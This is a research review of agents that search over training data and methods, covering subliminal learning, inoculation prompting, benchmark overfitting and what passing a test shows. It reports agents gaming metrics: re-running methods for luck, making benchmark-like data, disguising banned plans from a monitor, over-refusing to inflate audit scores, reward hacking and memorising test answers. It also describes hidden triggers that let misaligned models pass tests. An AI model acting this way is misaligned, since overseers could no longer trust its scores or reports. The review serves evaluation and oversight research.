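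One can also select such data instead of generating it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that takes ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected replies and picks those for which a model's preference for the preferred reply grows most when its system prompt describes the desired trait. The selected pairs look unrelated to the trait, but training on them produces it. Unlike the number lists, they also work on different student models, so this method is more useful to someone who controls only the choice of data.

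### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting limits what a model learns from bad data by changing how the data is framed. The developer gives the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained models did not show emergent misalignment when run without that prompt.

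A plausible reason is that the instruction already makes the model more likely to write bad code, so changing its general behaviour would reduce the loss by less. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) supports this with evidence that prompts that bring out the unwanted trait more strongly before training also inoculate better. Many prompts failed to bring out the trait before training, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor".

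The method also works in reinforcement learning. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat on their reward became more misaligned in general. Models trained with an instruction that described the cheating as acceptable scored much like models that had never cheated. *Shallow Beliefs* also first trained a model on documents that said cheating was compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief even under hostile questioning, but still became more misaligned in general.

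Inoculation doesn't remove what the model learned. In the insecure-code experiment, the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought back the misalignment, and even "You write secure code" brought back some of it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind such triggers. A recipe with the right sentence in its training data could therefore pass a test that lacks the trigger.

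### What these effects mean for a recipe searcher

These experiments fit Pope's view that gradient descent on data determines what a model learns, which also gives whoever picks the data power over the model. The insecure-code model and its control started from the same weights and trained on the same code, but the different requests in their training data produced very different models.

Fine-tuning results depend on more than the dataset, contrary to Betker's stronger claim that nothing else matters. Nief and colleagues changed only the LoRA rank, keeping the same numbers from the wolf-loving teacher and the same system prompt in training and testing, and the share of answers mentioning wolves ranged from 1% to 50.4%.

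The evidence is mixed on Pope's expectation that training mainly affects similar situations. Emergent misalignment is stronger when a question resembles the training data, but it also appears in conversations that have nothing to do with code. However, Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which the broad effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code. An agent can easily reach that share by writing an entire fine-tuning set, but not by adding a few documents to a pretraining corpus.

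An agent's main difficulty is that it can't reliably tell from a dataset what a model will learn. Emergent misalignment surprised the people who discovered it, and language models that searched the owl data for hidden references found none that explained the effect. In such cases, reasoning about the data gives an agent little advantage over a search that just trains models and measures them. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports some success in predicting unwanted effects before training by extracting features of a dataset from the model's activations. But its method needs access to those activations and predicts effects only for the dataset as a whole, so it can't identify the examples responsible.

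The effect of training data also depends on the starting model. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a model's activations before fine-tuning predict how misaligned its answers will be afterwards. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a trait passes to the student only if adding a matching pattern to the model's activations can already produce it. Traits involving some animals, such as raccoons and giraffes, couldn't be produced this way and didn't transfer. A searcher that tests its data on a small model therefore can't assume that a hidden effect will carry over to a large one, though ordinary example weights like those of Driss and colleagues seem to transfer well.

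Later training can weaken these effects. Betley and colleagues report that a fairly small number of harmless examples, even ones from another field, notably reduces emergent misalignment. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that subliminal transfer can peak early and then decline as training continues. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reduced this transfer by keeping the student close to its original behaviour early in fine-tuning, and kept much of the improvement on the intended task.

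How much this limits a searcher depends on when the outer loop scores the model. If the benchmark comes right after fine-tuning, the agent can put its most influential data at the end of the run, and the effect only has to last until the test. The effects of pretraining data have to last longer, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, before anyone measures them.

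## Agents that search over training data and methods

An agent that can choose both the data and the training method controls most of a recipe, though the model still learns by gradient descent. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents this freedom in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix ten alignment failures, unwanted tendencies such as lying under pressure or agreeing with whatever the user believes. The researchers tested the results on benchmarks the agents never saw.

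### The search loop

For each failure, four agents first read the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. Five more agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the leaderboard, searched the web and chose a method. It had to describe the method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code against the rules. If the monitor approved, the code trained a small open model of 2 to 7 billion weights for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator tested the model, and the agent posted the scores on a forum that all five could read.

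The rules banned benchmark data and any training data written by the agent or another stronger model, so an agent couldn't write answers for the small model to copy. In 74% of the methods, the small model generated some of its own training answers, usually from templates the agent had designed.

The agents' briefing included the scored benchmarks, the model's starting score on each, and the evaluator's method for combining the scores, but no test questions.

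### Scoring a recipe on several benchmarks

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, each with a perfect score of 1. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the recipe closed: **share closed = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)**. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product.

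Because the total is a geometric mean, an agent can't reach a high total by perfecting one benchmark and ignoring the rest. Suppose three benchmarks start at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and a recipe raises the first two to 0.8 and 0.9 but leaves the third unchanged. The recipe closes 60%, 75% and 0% of the gaps to a perfect score of 1. The ordinary average of these shares is 45%, but their geometric mean is zero because one share is zero. If the recipe also raises the third benchmark to 0.46, that share becomes 10% and the total rises to about 36%.

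Chen and colleagues tested what happens without this protection by having one team optimize for a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The winning recipe closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). The researchers concluded that the recipe had fitted surface features of one benchmark. That seems too strong, because the recipe also closed 69.4% of the gap on a fourth benchmark, which tests agents that use tools.

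In a larger version of the experiment, three teams each optimized for a different benchmark of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to help with harmful requests. All three teams raised their scores on their own benchmarks, but the winning recipes changed the average score on tests they hadn't optimized for by at most 0.03.

The evaluator also checked for lost abilities, using 300 general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 200 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 200 prompts with checkable instructions (IFEval). It disqualified a recipe if the 95% confidence interval for any of the three scores lay entirely below the starting model's interval.

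### Results on scored and unseen tests

The best recipes closed between 26% and 96% of the gap:

| Alignment failure | Unwanted behaviour | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
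| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request disguised by a trick | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
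| Sycophancy | Giving in to the user's belief instead of holding to the truth | 26% |

These scores are the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure, so luck inflates them somewhat. The held-out results avoid this problem because nobody used them to choose the top recipe on each leaderboard. That recipe beat the starting model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. Some held-out benchmarks were much closer to the scored ones than others. For power seeking, the researchers held out different games from the same benchmark, while for prompt injection they moved from plain text to agents that use tools.

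The researchers then used the held-out score to pick one of the leading recipes for each failure, and tested it in two more ways. They used it to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. They also ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test for several turns and rates its worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the starting models on almost every failure and conversation length.

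However, the recipes with the highest benchmark scores did about as well in the audits as middling ones. Chen and colleagues audited four recipes from different places on the leaderboard for each of two failures, deception and prompt injection. On prompt injection, a middling recipe lowered the starting model's rating from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. On deception, the middling recipe lowered the rating from 7.5 to 5.4, and the winner lowered it to 5.7. The researchers suggest that beyond a certain point, higher benchmark scores may stop reflecting safer behavior, or that such small models can't get much safer. They add that with only four recipes per failure, steady but slowing gains would look much like a plateau.

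The agents also beat human researchers, who, unlike the agents, couldn't test and revise their ideas. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours on each idea, and the best agent recipe outscored the best human idea on all seven failures the people worked on. Anthropic reports that six human proposals on deception closed 20% of the gap on average, and that the agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best of the six.

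### Costs within the margin of error

Instruction-following fell in all ten winning models. IFEval scores dropped by 9.5 to 12 points in the winning models for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. The recipes still passed because two confidence intervals separate only after a drop of about 11 to 13 points, since each extends six or seven points in either direction with 200 prompts. The reward-hacking recipe, which had the highest score, also lost ten points on school mathematics.

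Any one of these drops could be noise, but a drop in all ten searches is hard to explain that way, even though the searches used only five different starting models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check only rules out a collapse, so the version of their paper titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes general capability as "largely" preserved.

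Other losses were large enough for a check to catch. In two week-long searches on models with 32 and 72 billion weights, twelve agents tried to reduce ten failures at once, as measured by a Petri audit. A model can look safer in this audit by refusing more requests, including harmless ones, so the researchers had added a check for this exploit in advance.

On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best submission that passed every check scored 21.6, while one that refused too much scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed the refusal check. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the best valid submission scored 38.7, and all twelve rejected submissions that outscored it refused too much. The four highest scorers of those twelve had also become significantly worse at school mathematics.

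Both winners barely passed the refusal check, which rejected a submission if the lower end of the submission's confidence interval was above a fixed limit. For the smaller model, the winner's lower end was 1.024 and the limit was 1.024. For the larger model, they were 1.004 and 1.005. This fits Arbital's idea of the nearest unblocked strategy, because if refusing more raises the score, the best permitted recipe will tend to refuse about as much as the check allows. The amounts of refusal here were small on a scale of 1 to 10. Any outer loop that keeps the top permitted score will drift toward such a limit, whether or not its proposer understands the metric.

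### How unusual the recipes were

The agents mostly used the standard method from the literature for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a paper from 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely and a rejected one less likely. In two of the ten searches, the agents switched from one standard method to another that scored better.

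Suggestions from people made little difference. Chen and colleagues found that 30 searches in which agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 without one. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving each of five agents a different human idea made the team's methods more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. But in the weak-to-strong experiment that Anthropic published in April, the team with assigned directions did better.

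The winning deception recipe shows how the agents used data. The small model could correctly name the capital of Australia, but it gave a wrong answer if the user pressed for one or if the prompt already contained a false claim. Training the model to ignore such additions could also teach it to ignore legitimate instructions. So the agent built pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The training answers accepted the true statement and corrected the false one. Since the prompts were otherwise identical, gradient descent could fit both answers only by making the model respond to whether the statement was true.

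This is a clever use of data, but the best human proposal had the same core idea, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. To protect instruction-following, the agent also included examples of obeying formatting instructions, but deception was still among the five failures with the largest drops on IFEval.

To see whether more surprising recipes could compete, the researchers repeated two searches with a filter. A language model rated each proposal from 1 to 100 for how surprising it was. A rating of 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques, and 61 to 80 means something most researchers wouldn't think to try. The agents could train only proposals rated above 60. The filter raised the winning recipe's surprise rating from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking.

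On sycophancy, the share of the gap closed rose from 23% to 34%, but the novel recipe did worse in the audit and was only slightly better than the starting model. On power seeking, the score stayed at 41%, but the audit result was much better. These differences could partly be luck, because there was only one filtered search for each failure. Still, unusual recipes with competitive scores existed, and the agents didn't find them until someone blocked the ordinary ones. An agent that can reason about a metric won't necessarily find unusual recipes, because its reasoning may lead it to what the literature already recommends.

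### Cheating under close monitoring

After the ten main searches, a second monitor scanned the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. It confirmed the 39 attempts to cheat mentioned earlier, or 2.4% of the methods. Most were the 26 re-runs of unchanged methods, a practice that one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten attempts, an agent made training data that resembled a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the monitor that approved the code. (Some attempts combined these.)

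Only one of the 39 reached the top three on a leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well. None that used data made to resemble a benchmark ranked that high. So the only cheating that worked here relied on luck, as a blind sweep can, and required no understanding of the metric.

This is evidence against the claim that informed search readily finds exploits, but only for a setup in which the researchers had already blocked the most obvious ones. In the April experiment, agents submitted predictions, and some used the returned scores to infer hidden labels. Here they submitted a trained model, and the evaluator ran the tests. The monitor also had to approve every program before it ran. We can't tell how often the agents would have exploited the benchmarks without these precautions. The count also leaves out the models that refused too much, because those came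 from the two later searches.

It can also be hard to say what counts as cheating. One of the agents caught copying a benchmark's format had written formatting exercises that resembled IFEval and planned to describe them to the monitor as generic. The monitor approved the winning deception recipe, which also used checkable formatting instructions and openly said they were modeled on IFEval.

The monitors may have missed some cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when agents optimize for approval, the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. In its reasoning, one agent in the August study planned something similar. It would vary the wording of a banned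 exercise until it could defend the exercise as a general pattern.

### What an agent can do with data alone

In another search, Chen and colleagues let the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data but not change the training method. It worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had received some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. The metric was again a Petri audit of ten failures, with checks for excessive refusals and for models that notice they are being tested.

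The agent tried over 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had around 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data. By comparison, the open model family Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on the agent's best dataset closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, while the released version of Claude Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

The 65% is the best of many attempts on the audit that guided the search, and the researchers report no held-out test for this run. The released model also had to do many things well that the audit doesn't measure. Even so, a few thousand well-chosen examples moved a frontier model most of the way to the released model's score, using gradient descent and the same training method throughout.

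Another experiment in the same study seems to point the other way. On sycophancy, the researchers repeated the search on a model with 2 billion weights under different restrictions:

| What the agents could change | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Public data only, with ordinary fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Any permitted data, with ordinary fine-tuning | 4.5% |
| Any permitted data, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
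| Any permitted data and method | 26.4% |

Self-distillation adds a loss term that keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to those of a frozen copy of itself. If the copy gets the question without the user's mistaken opinion, the model learns to answer as though the opinion weren't there. The unrestricted agents often improved the copy further by adjusting its activations to make it less sycophantic. Chen and colleagues concluded that the training objective mattered more than the data for this failure.

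The geometric mean exaggerates the difference. With ordinary fine-tuning, the agents closed 37% to 41% of the gap on a benchmark about giving feedback but only 1% to 2% on one about personal conflicts, and that one low result pulled the mean down. Each condition also had only one search. The data-only run used a different metric and a far larger model that had already had some alignment training, and any of these differences could explain why data helped so much more there.

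The line between data and objective is also less clear than the table suggests. The frozen copy's probabilities are a kind of training data, since they specify what the model should output, and they carry more information per token than a written answer does. If we count these probabilities as part of the dataset, Betker's claim that the dataset determines everything could still be consistent with this experiment. For a developer, it matters more that an agent restricted to writing text may miss recipes that an agent with access to the loss can find.

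More data didn't help much either. In seven of the ten main searches, the size of the training set had almost no correlation with the score. The typical set ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination.

### Comparisons with random data

Chen and colleagues compared the winning recipes with the starting models, human ideas and restricted versions of the search that still used agents. They didn't compare their agents with a blind sweep. On average, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a search, and most of their methods were variations on one standard approach. Once someone had coded that approach, a sweep over its variations might have done nearly as well.

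*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes random baselines. In one task, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol wrote rules for choosing 384 of 3,840 worked solutions, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. There are about 10⁵⁴⁰ possible selections, so a sweep could try only a tiny fraction of them. The researchers scored each model on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition and held back the 2025 competition as a final test.

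The model trained on the agents' selection solved 17 of the 30 problems from 2024 at least once in 32 attempts, while the model trained on a random selection solved 13. On the 2025 problems, which the agents had never seen, the first model solved 14 and the second solved 10. The first model was also correct in 14.9% of all its attempts on the 2025 problems, compared with 11.2% for the second. The advantage of the agents' selection therefore didn't depend only on quirks of the 2024 competition.

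But the system's strategy was the best of 15, while the baseline seems to have been a single random selection. A fairer comparison would be a blind sweep that trains on 15 random selections and keeps the one with the best 2024 score. Ding and colleagues also tested agents that designed each strategy without knowing earlier results. These agents scored lower than the full system by at least two of the 30 problems from 2024. This suggests that learning from earlier experiments helps, but the agents still used their knowledge of mathematics and training, so we can't infer from this how random selection would do.

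In one search on programming data, results from an early strategy suggested that repetitive solutions were harmful, and results from another showed that simply choosing shorter solutions didn't help. A third agent combined these findings and replaced repetitive solutions with less repetitive ones of similar length. This gave the best score of the 15 strategies in that search.

The searches could also go on too long. With three groups of agents working in parallel on the mathematics task, the average score on the 2024 problems rose from 47.8% to 54.4% late in the search, while the score on the 2025 problems fell from a peak of 46.7% to 41.1%, still well above the 33.3% of the random selection. The fall equals five problems across three searches, so it could be noise, but we would also expect it if the agents had begun to overfit the 2024 problems.

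An agent can also supply the options and leave part of the search to a statistical method. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, had an agent find datasets, write prompts for generating new data and list choices for each part of the recipe. A language model then suggested combinations, and a statistical model fitted to earlier results chose which one to train with. Using GPT-5.4 to improve a model with 1.7 billion weights, this system averaged 41.1 on six benchmarks, while the best system with an agent that searched freely averaged 15.4. With a larger model and a different agent, the scores were 53.8 and 40.8.

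Liu and colleagues also provided working code for preparing data, training and testing, so some of the lead may come from having fewer broken runs. Their design separates adding options from choosing among them, which an agent usually does together. The agent's distinctive contribution may lie more in adding options than in choosing, since a blind sweep could also draw from the finished list.

Agents that are free to add options don't always do so. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) found that agents matched strong published methods for selecting image-and-text data within ten rounds, but mostly by adjusting their current approach. When the researchers required them to adapt a published method in every round, the agents explored more widely, and one built a selection rule that beat those methods with a tenth of the data. *RSI-Prime* (2026) cites a similar finding that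 agents repaired their code and repeated training runs but rarely changed their initial strategy.

Some developers now train the searcher itself. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) builds practice environments from published research, starting from 281 tasks, and trains agents on records of frontier models improving other models in those environments. *DataChef* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write complete data recipes. On six tasks outside its training, the model's recipes performed about as well as those of human experts. If the reward for such a searcher has a flaw, reinforcement learning could train it to favour recipes that exploit the flaw, and it could keep producing them in later searches without having to rediscover the exploit.

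## What a good score shows after blind and after informed search

A bad model can sometimes pass a test. The more bad models pass, the weaker the evidence that a passing model is good, and an agent that understands the test can increase the number of bad models that pass.

### The same test under different searches

Suppose a developer has a long list of training recipes, and 10% of them produce aligned models, which do what people intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developer picks a recipe at random, trains a model and tests it once, at the end of training. If the model fails, the developer starts again with another random recipe. Out of 1,000 recipes, 100 produce aligned models, of which 90 pass. The other 900 produce misaligned models, of which 90 also pass. The first model to pass therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

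Suppose the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. If a small change to the weights would let any failing misaligned model pass, gradient descent can probably avoid the penalty by making that change. Misaligned models then pass as easily as aligned ones, and the chance that the model is aligned stays at about 10%. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is only a plausible guess, since nobody can say exactly how a penalty would change training.

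On these numbers, a test is far more useful for choosing among finished models than as a training target. But real developers choose less blindly than this, since they use earlier scores to pick the next recipe and usually keep the top scorer rather than the first model that passes.

An agent doing informed search can go further and produce passing models without changing the loss. Suppose it successfully designs a fifth of the 900 misaligned models to pass. Those 180 pass, along with 72 of the other 720 by chance, so the 90 aligned models that pass make up only about 26% of all passing models. If the agent designs all 900 to pass, the aligned share falls to about 9%, slightly below the original 10% because a few aligned models still fail the test.

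The agent may also find better recipes, which would raise the share of aligned models before any testing. We can combine the two effects using the odds that a model is aligned: **odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)**. In the blind search, the odds after a pass are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a 50% chance that the model is aligned. If the agent designs a fifth of the misaligned models to pass, their pass rate is 28% and the ratio falls from 9 to about 3.2. The share of aligned models would then have to rise from 10% to about 24% for a pass to still give a 50% chance. If the agent designs all the misaligned models to pass, the share would have to reach 53%.

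### Correlated recipes, rare alignment and training on the test

The calculation treats the recipes as independent, but recipes from one group of researchers tend to share assumptions and fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every recipe works and a 90% chance that none does. Resampling until a model passes then leaves the chance of alignment at 10% on average, because if no recipe works, the developer continues until a misaligned model passes. But the chance in a particular case depends on how many models failed first. It is 50% if the first model passes, 10% if the second is the first to pass, and about 1% if the third is.

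Defenders of the argument accept that it matters only if some recipes work and others don't. They expect this to be true even if alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

They also concede that a test helps little when alignment is very rare. If 1% of recipes produce aligned models, and those models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to only 2%. Several independent tests could help more, but a model would have to pass seven such tests before it was more likely aligned than not.

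Critics object to the advice never to train on a test. Early training may shape values that persist later, so training on an imperfect test could raise the share of aligned models by more than it weakens the test. For example, if training raised that share to 60% and made every model pass, the developer's model would have a 60% chance of being aligned, which is better than 50%. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

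The critics also think it is wasteful to discard failed models and draw again at random, since the failures show which ideas are bad. They are right, but a developer who uses the failures to rule out ideas is doing score-guided search, not a blind sweep. An agent can learn which ideas to drop from the same failures, or it can learn how to pass the test.

### What years of reuse did to benchmarks

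Machine learning researchers have tested new models on the same benchmarks for years, using earlier scores to choose each new experiment. In theory, this should fit their models to quirks of the test questions. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarizes two large studies from 2019 that looked for this effect and found little of it.

Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped noticeably on the new images, but models that had improved on the old test had mostly improved on the new one too. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. Competitors could see their scores on one part of the data while they worked, but their final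 ranking depended on a separate part. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

This history supports the sceptics. The competitors could reason about why they had scored well and had every incentive to do so, yet most of their gains were real. One explanation is that their models made very similar predictions, so many submissions amounted to only a few different attempts.

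However, in both studies the new data came from the same source or procedure as the old. Such a comparison shows whether a model has fitted particular images, but it can't detect a flaw that both test sets share, such as the mathematics team's whole-number answers.

Automated tuning has a similar record. Bertran and colleagues cite a 2025 reanalysis by Lennart Schneider and colleagues, who found that overfitting during tuning is common but usually mild. Occasionally the tuned settings did worse on new data than the defaults.

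### How far research agents' scores overstate their models

Bertran and colleagues ran the same kind of check on agents running on Claude Opus, which developed models for eight tasks, from classifying images to pretraining a small language model. The agents used scores on a validation set to choose what to try next, and the researchers kept a separate holdout set hidden from them. The validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight tasks, even after as many as several hundred attempts.

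In a second version, each agent learned only whether each new model beat its best so far, which is one bit of information. These agents did at least as well on the holdout data as those that saw full scores. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 percentage points.

One-bit feedback also allows a mathematical guarantee. If an agent may submit 50 models and the search ends at the seventh improvement, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers up to that point. The final model can depend on the validation data only through this sequence. Therefore, except with probability *δ*, the gap between a model's validation accuracy and its true accuracy is at most √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)), where *N* is the number of sequences and *n* is the number of validation examples. With 5,000 examples and *δ* = 0.05/7, the bound is 4.7 points. With the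 mathematics team's 500 problems, it is about 15 points, far too loose to confirm the team's gain from 41% to 47%.

The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize validation performance by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples.

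Bertran and colleagues then found a way to detect this overfitting. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the first agent's method, at most 128 tokens long. The fresh agent failed to match the validation result at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, and at only six of the other 64. The check works because such a short description can't hold hundreds of memorized answers. But the exploit "train the model to guess whole numbers below 100" takes only nine words to describe, so the check would miss it.

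Unreliable scoring can look like overfitting. In earlier studies, research agents' test results got worse during long searches. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this decline on 30 Kaggle competitions with agents that calculated their own validation scores, using data splits that could change between attempts. On average, the agents outperformed 56.8% of human entries after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72. When the researchers fixed the split, hid the answers and did the scoring themselves, the averages rose to 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72.

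Hambardzumyan and colleagues also kept more data out of the search. Using it to choose the final submission hardly changed the result, so the agents had not overfitted the search data much. The researchers attribute the earlier decline to lucky splits and faulty scoring code, including a bug that produced perfect validation scores on any split. They don't rule out real overfitting in longer searches. Zou and colleagues measured a gap between validation and test gains, but they recorded only its size and not which gain was higher, so it can't show whether the search overfitted.

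In an ordinary software project, one coding agent did memorize answers. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, asked two agents to write programs that work out which verses of the Quran a person recited from an error-filled transcript, and split the transcript by verse. The agents tried to lower an error score on 258 recordings, and the report on each failure included the correct verse numbers. OpenAI's Codex reached an average error of 0.007 over three runs, and Claude Code reached 0.078. But each of Codex's programs contained between 19 and 41 specific verse numbers, many of them answers to individual recordings, while Claude Code's programs contained none.

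The researchers then repeated the experiment with 151 recordings for the search and 107 for a hidden test. They told the agents about the test, removed the correct verses from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. Neither agent wrote verse numbers into its programs any more. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, we can't tell which of them stopped the memorizing.

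Codex's average error was 0.231 higher on the hidden test than on the search data, while Claude Code's was 0.052 higher. Most of Codex's gap came from one program that failed to reject a test recording that wasn't a recitation. Without that penalty, the gap shrinks to about 0.064. Codex's programs were also better than Claude Code's at finding and splitting verses on the hidden test, with an error of 0.085 compared with 0.121. The last part of Codex's optimization therefore neither improved nor worsened its results on new recordings.

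### Private variants on public leaderboards

Companies can also search by testing many finished models and publishing only the best result. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there shortly before releasing Llama 4.

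Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much its score would vary by chance. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error for the identical models overlap and that any developer may submit private variants. The margins do overlap, but a company that publishes only its highest score still benefits from the error. Arena's rules, updated in April 2026, require a developer to confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is the one it will release. This stops a company from swapping models after the test, but not from testing many and releasing the one that scores highest.

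Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on mixtures with different shares of Chatbot Arena data to show what a developer can gain by training for the metric. On a test that closely resembles the leaderboard, raising the Arena share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. This gain would probably persist in a second round of voting, unlike a score that was high by chance.

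Statisticians can correct for luck if they know how many variants a company tried and how similar those variants are. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, note that variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so much of the luck in their scores is shared. In their scenarios, 27 variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent models.

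Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models by benchmark accuracy. Correcting for selection among private variants hardly matters for most of these pairs, because in 391 of them the lead was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better even without such selection. One of the other three leads would lose its support if the developer had secretly tried just three variants.

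The winner's curse also distorts scores below first place. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate the distortion at every rank by repeatedly resampling the benchmark's tasks, and then adjust the scores. Like Yang and Chen, they assume a fixed set of models. Yang and Chen explicitly exclude models that a developer creates in response to benchmark results. Both methods can therefore correct the top score of a blind sweep, but neither is guaranteed to work for an agent that designs each recipe after seeing how the last one scored.

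### Unseen tests and unlike metrics

A second test helps much more if the searcher doesn't know about it. Suppose the second test also passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Starting again from recipes of which 10% work, we can calculate the chance that a model is aligned once it has passed:

| Misaligned models that the agent designs to pass every known test | One known test | Two known tests | One known and one hidden test |
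|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| A fifth | 26% | 30% | 76% |
| All | 9% | 8% | 47% |

After a blind search, a second test is equally useful whether or not it is secret. If the agent instead designs models to pass the tests it knows about, a second known test adds almost no information, but a secret one is still very useful.

This is true only if the hidden test doesn't share the first test's flaw. Some alignment researchers suggest checking for shared flaws by training a model against one misalignment detector and measuring how well the others still catch its bad behaviour. A cautious developer might train against few or none of its detectors, use some to choose among recipes, and save the best detectors for a final check.

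Once a developer uses the final hidden test to choose a program, the program's error on that test is no longer an independent estimate of how well it works. Askarbekuly and colleagues put the program with the best hidden-test result into production, and they acknowledge that this choice depended on the test.

Selecting on hidden data may also favour agents that exploit metrics less. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly rewrite the code of another. They kept a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions scored better on data hidden from it, averaged over three families of tasks. On GPU programming tasks outside those families, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to a still high 32%. This result comes from one search at Weco AI, a company that develops such agents.

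Several different kinds of metrics can help even when the searcher knows all of them. When Chen and colleagues' agents optimized for a single jailbreak benchmark, the gains hardly carried over to other tests. With more metrics, an agent has to find an exploit for each one or a single exploit that works on all of them, and at some point training a good model becomes easier. But this protects only qualities that at least one metric measures.

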